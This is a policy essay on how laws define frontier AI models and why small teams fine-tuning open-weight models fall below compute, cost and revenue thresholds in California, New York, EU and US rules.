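Imagine five people with no revenue who take a strong open-weight model and spend $50,000 on rented chips to make it better at finding software flaws. At the October 2026 price, that buys about 18,000 H100-hours, or 2.6×10^22 operations. Legislators and researchers have suggested five main kinds of dividing line, and the team falls far below four of them:

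| Dividing line | Example | The imagined team | Does the line catch it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 10^26 operations | 2.6×10^22 operations, about 1/3,800 | No |
| Training cost | $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning | $50,000 | No |
| Revenue | $500 million a year | Nothing | No |
| Research spending | $1 billion a year | $50,000 plus salaries | No |
| Tested capability | A set score on a hacking test | Whatever the altered model scores | Possibly |

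### What each line catches and misses

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the main advantages of a compute threshold. Training compute is easy to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply. More compute also tends to mean more capability. The paper warns, however, that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

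Capable models can therefore fall below the legal thresholds if they are trained efficiently. DeepSeek-R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 but took an estimated 4×10^24 operations to train, less than half the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 1/25 of California's threshold of 10^26. If the compute needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take fewer than 10^25 in a little over two years.

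Specialised models fall below compute thresholds even more easily. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That many operations now cost about $190,000, so a small developer could exceed the threshold. But the largest protein model in Maiwald and colleagues' experiment took only about 1/18 as many operations, and AlphaFold took about 1/1,000 as many.

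A cost threshold can stop a law from covering more and more developers as chips get cheaper. The final version of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would also have covered fine-tuned versions of those models if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At the October 2026 price of an H100-hour, 10^26 operations cost about $190 million. If that price fell to $1.44, they would cost $100 million, and below that price the bill would not have covered some models above the compute threshold.

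It is hard to decide whose costs a cost-based threshold should count. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) give the example of a developer who spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that another developer spent $40 million training. They also discuss a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. They put its final training run at under $1,000, but the total research behind it at closer to $1 billion. The first figure looks too low, because with Epoch AI's estimate of 4 billion tokens, the run would cost about $3,200 at the October 2026 price. Even so, a regulator could defend almost any figure between the cost of the final run and the cost of all the research.

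Appenzeller and Perault prefer a revenue threshold because revenue is easier to calculate and shows whether a company can afford lawyers and auditors. They wrote for a16z, a venture capital firm whose AI start-ups would benefit from an exemption for low-revenue companies. Their concern about start-ups is reasonable, since a young company may spend heavily on training long before it earns anything. But they suggest that a Texas proposal with a $100 billion threshold would probably separate start-ups from larger companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both earned far less than that in 2025, so the threshold would have exempted two of the leading labs.

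A research-spending threshold would cover a rich company that has not yet sold anything, but it could miss an efficient one. Even DeepSeek might have stayed below a threshold of $1 billion a year, because its estimated hardware spending of well over $500 million was a total, not a yearly figure.

A capability threshold is the most direct kind, and the only one that might cover the five-person team, because the team's model keeps most of what the original could do. An early version of SB 1047 would have covered any model trained with enough compute to be expected to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. But someone has to measure the capability, and developers would have a reason not to test for dangerous capabilities if finding them brought legal duties. A regulator also can't test a model from a team it doesn't know about.

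### The rules in California, New York and the EU

California and New York combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. The EU relies mainly on a compute threshold but lets regulators add models that fall below it.

| | California | New York | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Compute line | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
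| Who has the heavier duties | Developers above the line with over $500 million in revenue | The same | Developers of models above the line, or of others the Commission selects |
| What the public sees | Safety framework, model reports, summaries of risk assessments | The same | A summary of the training data |
| What developers may withhold | Trade secrets and details that affect security or public safety | The same | Most documents, which go to regulators |
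| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Without undue delay |

The Californian act is SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Under the act, a model's compute total includes fine-tuning as well as the original training. If the imagined team's base model had already passed 10^26 operations, the altered version could count as a frontier model. But the act defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. On the most natural reading, the team has no duties under the act even if its model exceeds the threshold.

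Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short report with each new model, giving basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they decide when a model is too dangerous, protect unreleased weights and manage risks from models they use internally. In their model reports, they must also summarise the results of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

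A company may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security if published. It has to describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use go confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The act doesn't require anyone to publish weights, training methods or data, so a wrongdoer with $1 million would learn very little from the documents.

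The act also contains a kind of marginal-risk test. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It excludes information only if people could already get it in a similar form from a source other than a general AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous answers by pointing out that an earlier open-weight model gave them too, which should help stop risk from building up in small steps.

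California's legislators chose to leave small developers out of the bill. According to a State Assembly committee analysis, they narrowed it to answer opponents by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removing models below the compute threshold. The final text says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose a catastrophic risk in future and may then need another law. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to make any change.

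New York brought its RAISE Act close to California's approach in March 2026. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that the act, as first signed, had a $100 million compute-cost threshold and covered models distilled from larger ones. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has neither provision. It exempts universities' academic research and requires large developers to register and pay for the office that supervises them. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened and that companies must complete it by 1 January 2027.

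Under New York's RAISE Act, only large developers face penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A smaller company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations still has to publish a report and disclose incidents. The act also bans it from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but Davis Polk (2026) points out that the act provides no way to enforce that ban against a smaller company.

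Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that also requires yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says the companies will publish redacted summaries and give the full audits to the state. These laws could be short-lived. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a draft bill from two members of the US House of Representatives that would bar states from regulating AI model development for three years. The bill would also require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks.

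The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also apply these duties to a model below this threshold, based on factors such as its abilities, data and number of users. California requires developers to disclose information to the public, while the EU mostly requires them to disclose it to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Under a voluntary EU code of practice, companies also publish summaries of their safety documents when this is needed to manage the risks, but they may leave out sensitive details.

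Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, people who modify a model take on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If they can't find or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 operations. That much compute would cost about $6.3 million, more than 100 times the imagined team's budget.

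For a less powerful general model, the fallback threshold is a third of 10^23 operations, which costs about $63,000, and the team would fall just short of it. A slightly bigger project would have to publish a summary of the data it had added, among other duties. This is the only current rule described here that a small developer could plausibly trigger by fine-tuning, and it applies to weaker base models, which are probably less dangerous.

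### Whether to regulate companies or models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large AI companies, whatever models they build. Their sample text would apply to anyone who spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year developing general AI. Ball joined the White House's science and technology office after co-writing the paper.

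They begin their objection to compute thresholds with OpenAI's o1, which came out around the time of the SB 1047 veto. Much of its ability came from reinforcement learning and from extra computation while answering, which a training threshold doesn't count. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics, yet almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

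Training compute also gets harder to measure as methods change. A regulator has to decide whether to count failed runs, or the compute that another model used to generate training data. If an AI system discovers a better design, it is unclear whether that system's compute should count toward models built with the design. States could answer these questions differently, and companies could adjust how they count compute to stay just below the threshold.

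Over time the threshold can also cover too many models. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will have passed 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Many of those will be well behind the frontier by then, while some efficient but dangerous models may fall below the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some risks don't come from any one model. A company might protect a valuable training method poorly, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. They compare AI companies to banks, whose products can suddenly become dangerous if their internal processes fail. A manufacturer's actions, by contrast, rarely make a drug riskier after it leaves the factory. An open-weight model fits neither comparison well, because its users can make it riskier after release.

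Supporters of compute thresholds can accept much of this criticism. Most defenders of SB 1047 regarded 10^26 operations as a rough way to identify the next generation of models, not as the point where danger begins. A rough threshold is acceptable if developers who cross it only have to publish a report, but much harder to defend if they need permission to release a model. The state laws impose their heavier duties only on developers that cross both the compute and revenue thresholds. This spares small companies, but it also exempts a rich company whose models are efficient enough to stay below the compute threshold.

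In July 2025, Anthropic proposed something closer to a company-based rule. Its plan would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a summary of their tests for each model, and would make false statements about compliance illegal. It suggested thresholds such as about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. It wanted to exempt smaller developers to avoid burdening start-ups whose models pose little risk of catastrophe or harm to national security.

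That reason is sound for most small developers who train their own models. It is weaker for a team that fine-tunes a powerful open-weight model, because the danger then depends on how much the original developer spent. Requiring such teams to publish reports would still do little about the worst cases, because a fraud ring wouldn't report honestly. Regulating the large company that decides whether to release the weights would probably do more, because its choice affects every small team that might build on them. This works only if the law can reach the company, and many of the best open-weight models come from China.

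### The American testing programme

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that classifies AI models by their tested capability. Agencies had until 1 August to create classified tests of hacking ability and decide what level makes a model a "covered frontier model", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Taking part is voluntary.

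Three people familiar with the White House's AI vetting programme said it would exempt open-weight models and concentrate on top products from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). White House officials told companies about the exemption at a meeting on 4 August, according to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* in The Straits Times.

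CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still hadn't published the framework in September, so the reasons have to come from officials' remarks. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and that formal regulation would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was finished. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the best American ones.

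Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. The Straits Times called the decision a setback for him. Anthropic competes with open-weight developers, so it has a commercial interest in making them face the same tests. But there is a good argument for testing open-weight models first, because their developers can't recall them if a problem turns up after release.

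Including open-weight models might not have changed much, because Chinese developers could have declined to take part. CAISI can also test their models once anyone can download them, as it did with GLM-5.2, although by then it can only warn people. The clearer loss is the chance to test open-weight models from American companies such as OpenAI before release, which those companies might have agreed to.

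### What can reach a small developer

Criminal law applies whatever a person's budget or computing power. Fraud, hacking and the distribution of child sexual abuse material are illegal with or without AI. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the June order also tells agencies to prioritise prosecuting cyberattacks that use AI. Some laws apply before the harm is done. For example, the UK bans adapting a model to produce child abuse images, which lets police act against the person who makes the tool.

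Deterrence depends on the chance of getting caught. In the earlier example, a million scam messages cost $320 to write and brought in about $50,000. If the fraudster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of conviction and would pay $1 million to avoid it, the expected penalty is $1,000, so the fraud is still profitable. Attackers in another country may be even less likely to be convicted. The threat of prison does little to deter someone who expects to die in an attack, and punishment comes too late to prevent a pandemic.

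Many attackers would need to buy synthetic DNA, which an AI model can't make for them. Suppliers can screen each order by comparing it with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. This screening works equally well whether the customer got advice from a frontier model, a small open-weight model or a textbook.

Many DNA suppliers screen orders voluntarily, and a US framework from 2024 applied only to purchases made with federal research money. A buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, split an order between several companies or use a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory. AI can also help disguise a dangerous sequence. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that screening software missed many toxic proteins that AI tools had redesigned. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. Screening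 DNA orders also doesn't stop anyone from making chemical weapons or obtaining natural samples of a pathogen.

Cloud providers and model hosts know more about small developers than a regulator does. They have payment details, and a host that runs a model can check requests for signs of abuse. A law could require them to identify customers, respond to reports and keep records for investigators. Sites that distribute models could remove versions altered specifically to produce illegal images.

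Cloud providers would struggle to recognise a dangerous project by its size. The imagined team's job uses about 25 chips for a month, much like an ordinary start-up's. RAND's simulations of digital crimes needed less computing power than many lawful businesses use. Inspecting what customers do would tell providers more, but it would expose customers' private data. A wrongdoer can also move to a host in another country or run a smaller model at home.

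Export controls affect small developers mainly through the companies whose models they download. A small team needs so few chips that it could rent them or buy older ones second-hand. The US restricts sales of advanced chips to China, which can slow the training of new open-weight models, but enforcement is difficult. In July 2026, a White House official accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and The Straits Times reports that Moonshot also had an agreement to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips through Alibaba.

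Controls on exporting weights have a similar gap. The January 2025 US rule, which the government withdrew that May, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not published weights. Such a rule could make it harder to sell or transfer a closed model abroad, but small developers mostly build on published models.
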